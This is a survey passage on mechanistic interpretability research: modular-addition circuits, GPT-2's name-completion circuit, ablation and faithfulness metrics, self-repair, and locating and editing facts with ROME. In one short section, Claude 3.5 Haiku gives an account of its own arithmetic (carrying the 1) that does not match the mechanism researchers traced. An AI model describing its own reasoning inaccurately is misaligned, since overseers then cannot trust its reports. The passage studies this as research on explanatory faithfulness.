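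These two methods did not cover most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed the team's strict test for circular embeddings, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left these for future work.

### One algorithm or two?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza are variants of one scheme. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares this scheme to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number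 must be 10, because no other number in the range is on both lists.

McCracken and colleagues argue that each frequency in a network supplies a looser version of such a list. A neuron responds strongly to a group of answers that are close together on its circle, and combining several frequencies leaves only one answer. This works even if *p* is prime and there are no exact remainders to use. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, the networks favoured frequencies that gave exact groups.

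The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. By one of the paper's theorems, for *p* = 113, four random frequencies are enough to give the correct answer a lead of more than 0.4 with probability at least one half. A modulus ten times larger needs only about two more frequencies for the same lead per frequency. In the trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

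In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the clock circuit does not arise naturally in practice. They downloaded one of Zhong's clock networks and one of the pizza networks, and examined the values going into the neurons. In both, these values formed the filled disc that the pizza method predicts. Comparisons across hundreds of networks gave the same result.

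This result counts against one part of the clock story, that attention adds the angles before the neurons receive them. It also changes step 2 of Nanda's account. The ablations described above acted on the neurons' outputs and the logits, so they could not show what attention had done earlier. The formula for the logits can still be right.

The difference Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs also remains. A researcher who wants to predict which sums a network will answer least confidently needs to know how much its scores depend on *a* − *b*, and the shared scheme leaves this out. McCracken and colleagues present their algorithm as a template that allows different implementations, just as two programs can search a road map in the same order but store their lists differently. Whether the clock and pizza count as one mechanism therefore depends on how much detail the explanation needs.

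### Testing whether two networks share an interpretation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare networks without first working out how either of them operates. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all these networks, so the method samples some:

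1. Make variants of network X by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, and do the same for network Y.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's, in both directions.
3. Check whether a variant of X is closer to another variant of X than to a variant of Y, and repeat the comparison starting from Y.

If X and Y work differently, their variants should nearly always be closest to their own kind. If they work the same way, this should happen only about half the time. Sun and Toneva turn the results into a score called congruity, 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|, where *n* is the number of rounds and *s* is the number of times a variant was closer to its own kind. Each round has two comparisons, so if variants are always closer to their own kind, *s*/*n* is 2 and congruity is 0. If this happens in half the comparisons, *s*/*n* is 1 and congruity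 is 1.

They tested the method on networks whose underlying programs were known. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting. Using the technique from InterpBench, they made 100 networks for each program. Networks with the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected partial similarity.

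Sun and Toneva did not test modular addition, and the method might not settle that dispute, because the level at which it compares networks depends on which changes researchers treat as harmless. Its use of a linear comparison could also affect the result. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied networks that receive *a* and *b* separately, and found that these keep all four cosines and sines, while a pizza network keeps only two sums. They count both as the same family because a linear transformation turns the four values into the two sums. But no linear transformation can recover the four values from the sums, so a test that requires a transformation in each direction might classify the networks as different.

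### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Language models learn arithmetic as one of a huge number of tasks. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. It used attribution graphs, which trace how learned features influence an answer.

For 36 + 59, researchers found two paths working in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the answer. The other works out the last digit, using features that act like entries in an addition table. In this case, a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model needs both paths to determine the answer. If the estimate is from 88 to 97, for example, the answer must be 95, because no other number in that range ends in 5.

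The last-digit path does modular addition with *p* = 10. A lookup table for ten digits is small enough to be practical, so a general method such as rotation is less necessary.

When asked how it got the answer, the model said it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, as taught in schools. That method also gives 95, so the answer alone can't show that the description is wrong. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. Its training text has many examples of people carrying the 1 but doesn't show the computation between a transformer's layers.

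*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. The school method is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to Haiku on this sum.

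Other studies have found both waves and rules of thumb in language models. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that neuron layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly work out remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that three mid-sized models arrange numbers along a helix, which circles like the clock but also climbs as the numbers get larger. It proposes that the models add by a version of the clock method.

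In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues instead concluded that an unordered collection of simple rules explains most of the models' accuracy. They found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range. The two accounts may partly describe the same mechanism in different words. A neuron whose activation follows a wave that repeats every ten numbers will also look like a neuron with a rule about last digits. The disagreement matters more for sums outside the usual range, where a general method should keep working but a collection of separate rules may have gaps.

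### Explanatory optimism and the choice of easy tasks

Modular addition shows that people can sometimes reconstruct a method that nobody programmed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask whether people can understand networks in general. Their strong principle of explanatory optimism is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, and the weak principle is that they can understand most of it. The principles would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which people could never grasp even with good explanations and plenty of time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer both principles as conjectures, without arguing for them, and leave the class of systems to be defined later. But they think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if even the weak principle is false.

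The rotation method is some evidence for optimism. Few programmers would think of adding this way, but anyone who knows school trigonometry can follow it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, and this method compresses a table of 12,769 answers into five frequencies and one formula.

Zhong and colleagues say that mathematical tasks make useful tests because people already understand them. But such tasks are also more likely to have a neat solution for a network to find, so success on them is a poor guide to how often neat solutions exist elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a small network with a single circuit, and that their progress measures apply only to this task.

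Even on this task, the explanation is incomplete. Researchers took almost two years to explain how the neurons contribute, and many of Zhong's networks had embeddings that fit neither the clock nor the pizza algorithm. A network with no trainable embedding and only one layer of neurons uses every possible frequency. If researchers add a trainable embedding or another layer, it uses only a few. McCracken and colleagues found how to cause this change, but they don't know why it happens.

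Lindsey and colleagues' experience with Claude 3.5 Haiku is a better guide to larger models, although it comes from one model and one method. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the mechanism. The tools may have missed something, so these failures don't show that the model uses alien concepts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some models may rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". A person could understand every heuristic and still be unable to predict what thousands of them will do together. The strong principle allows people unlimited time, written notes and other tools, so it could be true of a model whose explanation is far too long for anyone to check before release.

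## Finding by ablation which parts of GPT-2 complete a sentence

A language model uses the same parts for many tasks, so explaining how it does one task requires first finding the parts that matter for it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for such parts in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The circuit they described became the standard example of one in a language model, and later researchers have used it to test their own methods and doubts.

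The task is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "Mary", the indirect object, than to "John". Wang's team generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other. GPT-2 gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

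A person could do the task by listing the names, dropping any that occurs twice, and outputting the remaining name. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads do roughly this.

### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output and lets every later part react, so it can't show whether the head affects the answer directly or only through another head. Wang's team developed path patching, which changes only what one head sends to one chosen receiver. The replacement activations come from a sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". Because no name occurs twice, the sentence lacks the information needed for the task.

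1. Run the model on both sentences and save every head's activation.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give the sending head its activation from the three-name sentence and hold all other heads at their original values. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original sentence a last time, change only the receiver's input to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

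The team began with the final logits as the receiver. Patching three heads in the late layers caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads attended strongly to the correct name and seemed to copy whatever name they attended to. To check this, the team calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

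Next they asked what directs these "name movers" to the right name. They looked for earlier heads that affect the name movers' queries and found four. They then looked for the heads that feed into those four, and repeated this step back through the network.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
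| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal that "John" is a repeat |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
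| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly move names when the three name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads use both the identity of the repeated word and the position where it first occurred, but position matters more. The researchers patched these heads with activations from sentences in which they had altered one or both kinds of information. With a random name in the right position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the right name but the position reversed, it fell to −0.99. With both reversed, it fell to −3.16, so GPT-2 favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had originally favoured "Mary".

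Wang and colleagues also describe the circuit as 1.1% of the model, because they counted each head separately at each position in the sentence. The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the model's heads. They left the neuron layers out of the analysis. Removing any single neuron layer after the first did little harm, but removing all the layers after the first made the model unable to do the task.

### What zero, mean and resampling ablation ask

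To test the circuit, the team had to switch off everything else, and there are several ways to do that. Suppose that a head's activation is 12 when the answer is "Mary" and 8 when it is "John". The 10 that both have in common might tell later layers to expect a name, while the remaining +2 or −2 indicates which name. These are the options on a "Mary" sentence:

| Ablation | New value | What the experiment asks |
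|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens without anything from this head? |
| Mean | 10 | What happens without the information about which name? |
| Resampling, from a "John" sentence | 8 | What happens with information from a different sentence? |

Zero ablation also gives later layers a value they may never receive in normal use, and Wang's team found its results noisy. They used mean ablation instead, averaging over sentences with three different names. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name repeats, which is part of what the circuit has to detect.

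Resampling also works in reverse, by putting a good activation into a bad run. Take a corrupted sentence in which Anna gives the drink, so that "Mary" and "John" are equally suitable. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Run | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
|---|---|
| Intact sentence | 3.6 |
| Corrupted sentence | 0.2 |
| Corrupted sentence, with one head's activation from the intact run | 1.9 |

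The share restored is (patched − corrupted) / (intact − corrupted), which is 1.7/3.4, or 50%. If the researcher instead puts the corrupted activation into the intact run, the difference falls only from 3.6 to 3.1, so by this measure the head accounts for 0.5/3.4, or 15%. These figures can both be right, because the head's information is enough to produce half the effect when nothing else supplies it, but other parts of the network make up most of the loss when the head's activation is corrupted.

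### Faithful but incomplete

With everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, the logit difference was 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the whole model. The circuit's faithfulness was therefore 87%.

A much simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the negative name movers, scored about as well on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues realised that faithfulness could not detect missing parts, because if a network has two separate routes to the same answer, either route alone can be perfectly faithful. They added a completeness test, removing the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the removal should affect both equally.

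The full circuit passed this test when the team removed heads at random or one group at a time, and the simpler circuit did not. But the team then searched for the sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ most, and found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original effect. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the team could not explain them.

They also used the circuit to predict a weakness. If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something, GPT-2 favoured the wrong name, "John", 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. A control sentence that repeated "John" instead did not raise the error rate. The prediction was right, though someone could have thought of the test without knowing the circuit. The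 result is also evidence that the three-step procedure is incomplete. That procedure leaves no name to output when both are repeated, yet GPT-2 still favoured the correct one 77% of the time.

### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Wang's team discovered the backup heads by removing all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to contribute much more, and even one of the negative name movers now supported the right answer. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a drop of about 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. When they also removed the eight backups, the damage was 1.9 times the total from removing each head separately.

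Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any of them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they ablated one layer of attention heads, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some neuron layers that normally lower the logit of the most likely token also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together made up for about 70% of what was lost. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

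Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with how much that logit changed when they ablated the head. If a head directly adds 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. This repair was common but rarely complete, and it varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

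Some of this repair occurs because the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the other contributions slightly larger. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 14.5, and if the smaller divisor increases this by 2%, the logit becomes 14.79. It has fallen by only 0.21, even though no other part of the model has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, but they warn that the figure is only a rough guide.

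Erasure is another reason that removing a head can lower a logit by less than the head added. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response. The logit then falls by only 0.3, as if something had repaired the other 0.7.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this second process explains self-repair in general. They say certain components always push against a signal in proportion to its strength, so they push less when an ablation weakens it. They assign every ablation a dose on a scale where +1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation for the opposite answer and 0 is halfway between. For the invented head above, mean ablation is a dose of 0, resampling from a "John" sentence is −1, and zero ablation is −5.

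The team tested this on true-or-false questions in four models. Of 81 components, 68 responded in proportion to the dose, and 52 of those opposed the signal. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern. This is good evidence that much apparent repair is already present before any ablation, but weaker evidence for a single cause. Three of the ten heads did not fit, and the researchers had chosen the 81 components for their effect on words related to truth and falsity. In their experiments, the rescaling effect was at most 4.5% of the response they checked, so the mix of causes seems to depend on the model and task.

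Components can counteract one another without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers in five of seven model families tend to reverse part of what the previous layer added. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

The name "backup" may be misleading. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads also move names in ordinary text, with no ablation. They look like backups only on Wang's sentences, where the earlier name movers usually move the name. The Donkey Kong transistors had the same problem, a label based on one narrow task.

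### What compensation does to claims of necessity

Biologists have the same difficulty, because living things also compensate for lost parts. After a stroke, people may regain some of their speech as other areas of the brain take over. Researchers can delete most of the genes in baker's yeast one at a time without killing the cell, but deleting certain pairs is fatal, much as GPT-2 can still complete the sentence without its name movers unless the backups are removed too. In zebrafish, temporarily blocking a gene called *egfl7* causes severe defects in the blood vessels, but most fish with a permanently disabled copy develop normal vessels because related genes become more active.

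Brains and embryos need time to rewire connections or change gene activity. GPT-2's weights stay the same after an ablation, and the compensation appears within the same run, so whatever makes up for the loss was already in the network, like a duplicate gene. Researchers can also hold every other part at its original value and measure the direct effect of the missing one, which is almost impossible in an animal. This tests for a direct cause in Woodward's sense. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect because it lets the rest of the network react.

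So a part may produce the behaviour whenever it is present, even if ablating it changes nothing. A part with no effect in the intact model may also become essential once another part is ablated. Gong and colleagues prove that scores based on ablating single parts of an intact model can't always distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant part.

One way to find the backup heads is to measure every head's effect before and after removing the name movers, and look for the heads whose effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups. The method works only if the researcher already knows which main parts to remove.

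Partial repair matters less to someone who only wants a list of the important parts. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, and will still stand out even if ablation underestimates their importance. Researchers may, however, wrongly include or leave out parts near the cut-off.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Even without self-repair, a faithfulness score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices, including which replacement value to use, which positions in the text to ablate, and whether to ablate a whole head or only one of its connections. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices.

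GPT-2's name circuit scored 87% under Wang's procedure. Under other reasonable procedures, scores ranged from below zero, where the circuit ranks the wrong name higher, to above 100%, where it separates the names more strongly than the whole model does. The median was well over 100% when Miller and colleagues ablated single connections at specific positions, the method they consider the best match to what Wang's team claimed.

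A circuit's percentage score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. Suppose the logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5 for the whole model, and 3 and 1 for the circuit. Wang's team divided the circuit's average by the model's, which here gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Working out a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. A good average can also hide poor matches on individual sentences, as it does in this example and as Miller and colleagues found in the real circuit.

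Some of these disagreements have no correct answer, because the procedures test different tasks. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to produce that information as well as determine which name it should be. Mean ablation leaves the information in place, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Miller and colleagues found the same thing in a compiled model whose program they knew. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input, so the circuit needed it under zero ablation but not under resampling. Three automatic methods that used resampling seemed to make mistakes when the researchers scored them against the zero-ablation circuit, but all three were perfect when scored against the resampling circuit.

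Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness scores at least rank competing circuits correctly. They ran four automatic methods on four language tasks, including Wang's, and compared pairs of circuits of equal size. For each pair, they checked which circuit more often gave the right kind of answer on new prompts. On three of the tasks, this meant the answer the whole model gave. They then checked whether that circuit also had the higher faithfulness score, based on how closely its output probabilities matched the model's.

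| Method | How it chooses connections | Pairs in which the worse circuit scored higher | Average loss in behaviour, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Estimates effects from gradients | 15.9% | 1.8 |
| EAP-IG | Uses a more careful gradient estimate | 24.4% | 1.1 |
| ACDC | Ablates connections one by one | 20.6% | 0.9 |
| Edge-SP | Learns which connections to keep | 13.2% | 2.0 |

These errors are frequent but mostly small. Some disagreement is also natural, since a circuit can closely match the model's probabilities and still give a different answer when two options are nearly tied. Other ablations can make the errors much worse. The researchers made circuits by editing a known one and compared them in pairs on a task of completing a range of years with a later year. The worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation. In the pairs misranked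 under zero ablation, the circuit that scored higher was actually worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

Geng's team suspected that the replacement activations were disturbing the parts inside the circuit, which still take input from outside it. They chose 100 pairs with a persistent error and restored some of the intact model's signals to both circuits. In 96 pairs, the better circuit then scored higher, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. In 60 of those pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. Because the team tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, the result shows that disturbed inputs can cause such errors, but not that the errors would be easy to correct without knowing the right answer.

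Their measure of behaviour has the same limitation as the scores. Because a circuit can't run by itself, the researchers again had to fill in the rest of the network with resampled activations, so "better" means better under resampling.

### When several circuits pass the same tests

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence, given certain assumptions, allows only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) applies this idea to explanations of networks. It found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. These were small networks trained on toy tasks, for which researchers could list every candidate explanation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looks for alternatives in real language models, and finds that they are common when a model's confidence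 in its answer is low and rarer when it is high. In one of its studies, zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

How different two circuits look also depends on how researchers compare them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in simple formal proofs. Two models' circuits shared few connections between components, sometimes barely more than chance would produce. The overlap between their ten top-scoring attention heads was high, but it fell sharply once the researchers broke ties at random.

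For example, suppose the same two heads clearly score highest in both models, and the same 100 others tie for the remaining eight places. If the program always takes tied heads in numerical order, it picks the same eight for both models, and the overlap is ten out of ten. If it picks at random, the models share fewer than one of those eight on average, so the average overlap is below three.

One response is to report a range of scores. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their exact procedure and to give worst cases as well as averages. For Wang's circuit, scores from several procedures would have been more informative than 87% alone, because readers would have seen how much the result depended on the choice of ablation.

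Researchers can also look for rival circuits and test where their predictions differ. Sheng and Fu describe recent work on finding faithful circuits that share as few parts as possible. After finding two such circuits, researchers can ablate the first in the whole model. If the behaviour survives, the second may be a real alternative route, and a complete explanation should include both. If the behaviour fails, the second circuit may have worked only with the artificial inputs of the test. Where two accounts predict the same result for every intervention, choosing between them does not affect prediction or control.

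A third response is to describe the mechanism in less detail. Sheng and Fu summarise work by Tigges and colleagues, who found that algorithms and types of component can persist across training and model size even when the individual heads involved change. The description "detect the repeated name and copy the other one" might therefore hold for many models in which Wang's list of 26 heads would be wrong. A coarser description still has to predict the effects of interventions, and this one does not yet explain why GPT-2 usually finds the right name when both names are repeated.

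## Locating a fact in a language model and changing it

Researchers look for the parts of a model behind a behaviour partly so that they can change it. A developer may want to correct an outdated fact in a language model or remove someone's phone number, but retraining the whole model would cost too much. The natural alternative is to find where the model stores the fact and edit it there. Experiments since 2022 have shown that this often works, but not always for the reason people expected.

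### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a version of activation patching called causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works like this:

1. Run the model normally and save every activation.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle". The model loses most of the information about which building this is, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
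3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the later layers react. Do this for every token and layer in turn.

Suppose the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.9 to 0.1, and restoring one activation raises it to 0.5. The total effect of the noise is then 0.8, and the indirect effect of that activation is 0.4.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and found a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to answer there. At the subject's last token, restoring the neuron layers had a much larger effect than restoring attention (up to 6.6 points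 versus 1.6).

They concluded that neuron layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject as the model reads the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries these facts to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well.

### Rewriting the fact with ROME

To test this idea, the team built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one weight matrix in one neuron layer. The matrix, *W*, turns the activations of the layer's neurons into the layer's output. Meng and colleagues treat it as a memory: given a key *k*, which identifies the subject, it returns a value *v* = *Wk*, which holds facts about the subject. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

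1. Run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle", and average the neurons' activations at the last token. This is the key.
2. Search for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it continues "Space Needle is a". This is the new value.
3. Change *W* so that the key returns the new value, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

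The third step has an exact solution:

*W*(new) = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

Here *C* describes how keys vary in ordinary text. In the simplest case, it can be left out. If *k* is (1, 0), the old value is (2, 1) and the new one should be (0, 3), then Λ is (−2, 2). The key (0, 1) still returns its old value, but the output for the key (0.5, 0.5), which partly resembles *k*, changes by half of Λ.

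The team tested ROME on false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". After an edit, GPT-2 XL almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, including on 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. On similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer remained more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced this to 40.4%. The model edited to make Curie a physician wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it still gave astronomy as the physicist Robert Millikan's field, as it had before the edit.

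Edits generalised best when made around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

### Does the traced layer predict the best layer to edit?

Tracing and editing agreed when their results were averaged over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they also agree for individual facts. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing that fact should work best in the layers where its tracing effect is strongest.

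They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. For each fact and layer, they measured how far tracing restored the lost probability. They then edited the same layer with ROME and measured how far the probability of the new answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two measurements was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits at layer 6 succeeded.

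Knowing which layer had been edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

The first of these figures is less impressive than it looks, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. The poor results at the last layer probably account for most of the variation, which left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the model to give the right answer despite the noise. In these experiments the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL and with a second dataset.

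*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that confirms the finding on more models. Tracing can also be unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), changing "The Space Needle is located in downtown" to "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" moved the traced layer from 18 to 14. Three prompts about the Eiffel Tower gave layers 16, 12 and 20.

How closely tracing results match editing results depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing in two models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. The correlation across layers was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other. In a model that handles images and text, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that editing the traced layers worked slightly better than editing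 the last three layers on four of five measures, and worse on the fifth. Some developers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit, as in *Moir* (2026).

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a large enough addition in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. Suppose layers 16 to 18 each raise the logit of "Seattle" by 2. An edit to layer 6 that raises the logit of "Paris" by 10 will leave "Paris" higher, although layer 6 never stored anything about Seattle. This fits Meng's conjecture about the middle layers. Hase and colleagues still find it puzzling, because later layers depend on the right kind of input from earlier ones.

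They also point out that tracing and editing answer different causal questions. Tracing identifies activations that restore the old answer when the subject is obscured, while editing requires weights that can produce a new answer when the subject is clear. In Woodward's terms, these are different interventions with different outcomes, so layer 17 can be the right answer to one question and layer 6 to the other. An activation may also carry a fact that weights in an earlier layer supplied.

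If so, a successful edit is poor evidence about location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how misleading such evidence can be. Wang and Veitch used probes to choose the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a simple correction to these heads' activations made the model's answers more truthful, while the same procedure on random heads often had no noticeable effect. Most researchers would have taken this as good evidence that the 16 heads encode truthfulness.

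Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The random heads now often did as well as the chosen ones, which had looked special mainly because the first edits were weak. Both sets came close to the result of fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own.

### Finding the lookup mechanism

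Hase's result leaves open whether a better account of the mechanism would help with editing. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that it does. They distinguish the parts of a model that look up a fact from those that extract it and turn it into an answer. Tracing tends to pick out the extraction parts because they strongly affect the output. But if an edit changes only extraction, the fact is still in the network, and the model may still give it in answer to a different question.

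Guo and colleagues studied three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using facts about which sport each athlete plays. To find the lookup layers, they trained a probe at every layer to predict the athlete's sport, and chose the neuron layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply. They then fine-tuned only those layers to give 16 or 64 athletes a new sport. For comparison, they also edited parts chosen by tracing, parts chosen at random, and the whole model.

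To check whether the edits had removed the old facts, the researchers retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the old facts after edits to traced parts, and about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. On multiple-choice questions, models with edited lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models with edits to traced parts. Probes could also identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models with edits to traced parts.

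The relearning figures come from one task. On the others, retraining brought the facts back too easily or hardly at all, whichever parts the team had edited. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites a less hopeful 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, in which success at unlearning did not depend on targeting the weights that localisation methods identified.

In all these studies, nobody knows where the facts really are, so Boglioni and colleagues chose the location in advance. They trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. In most layers, they let each group's details change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the weights. They then checked whether unlearning methods changed the right weights, using a score that is 0.5 for indiscriminate changes and 1 for perfect targeting.

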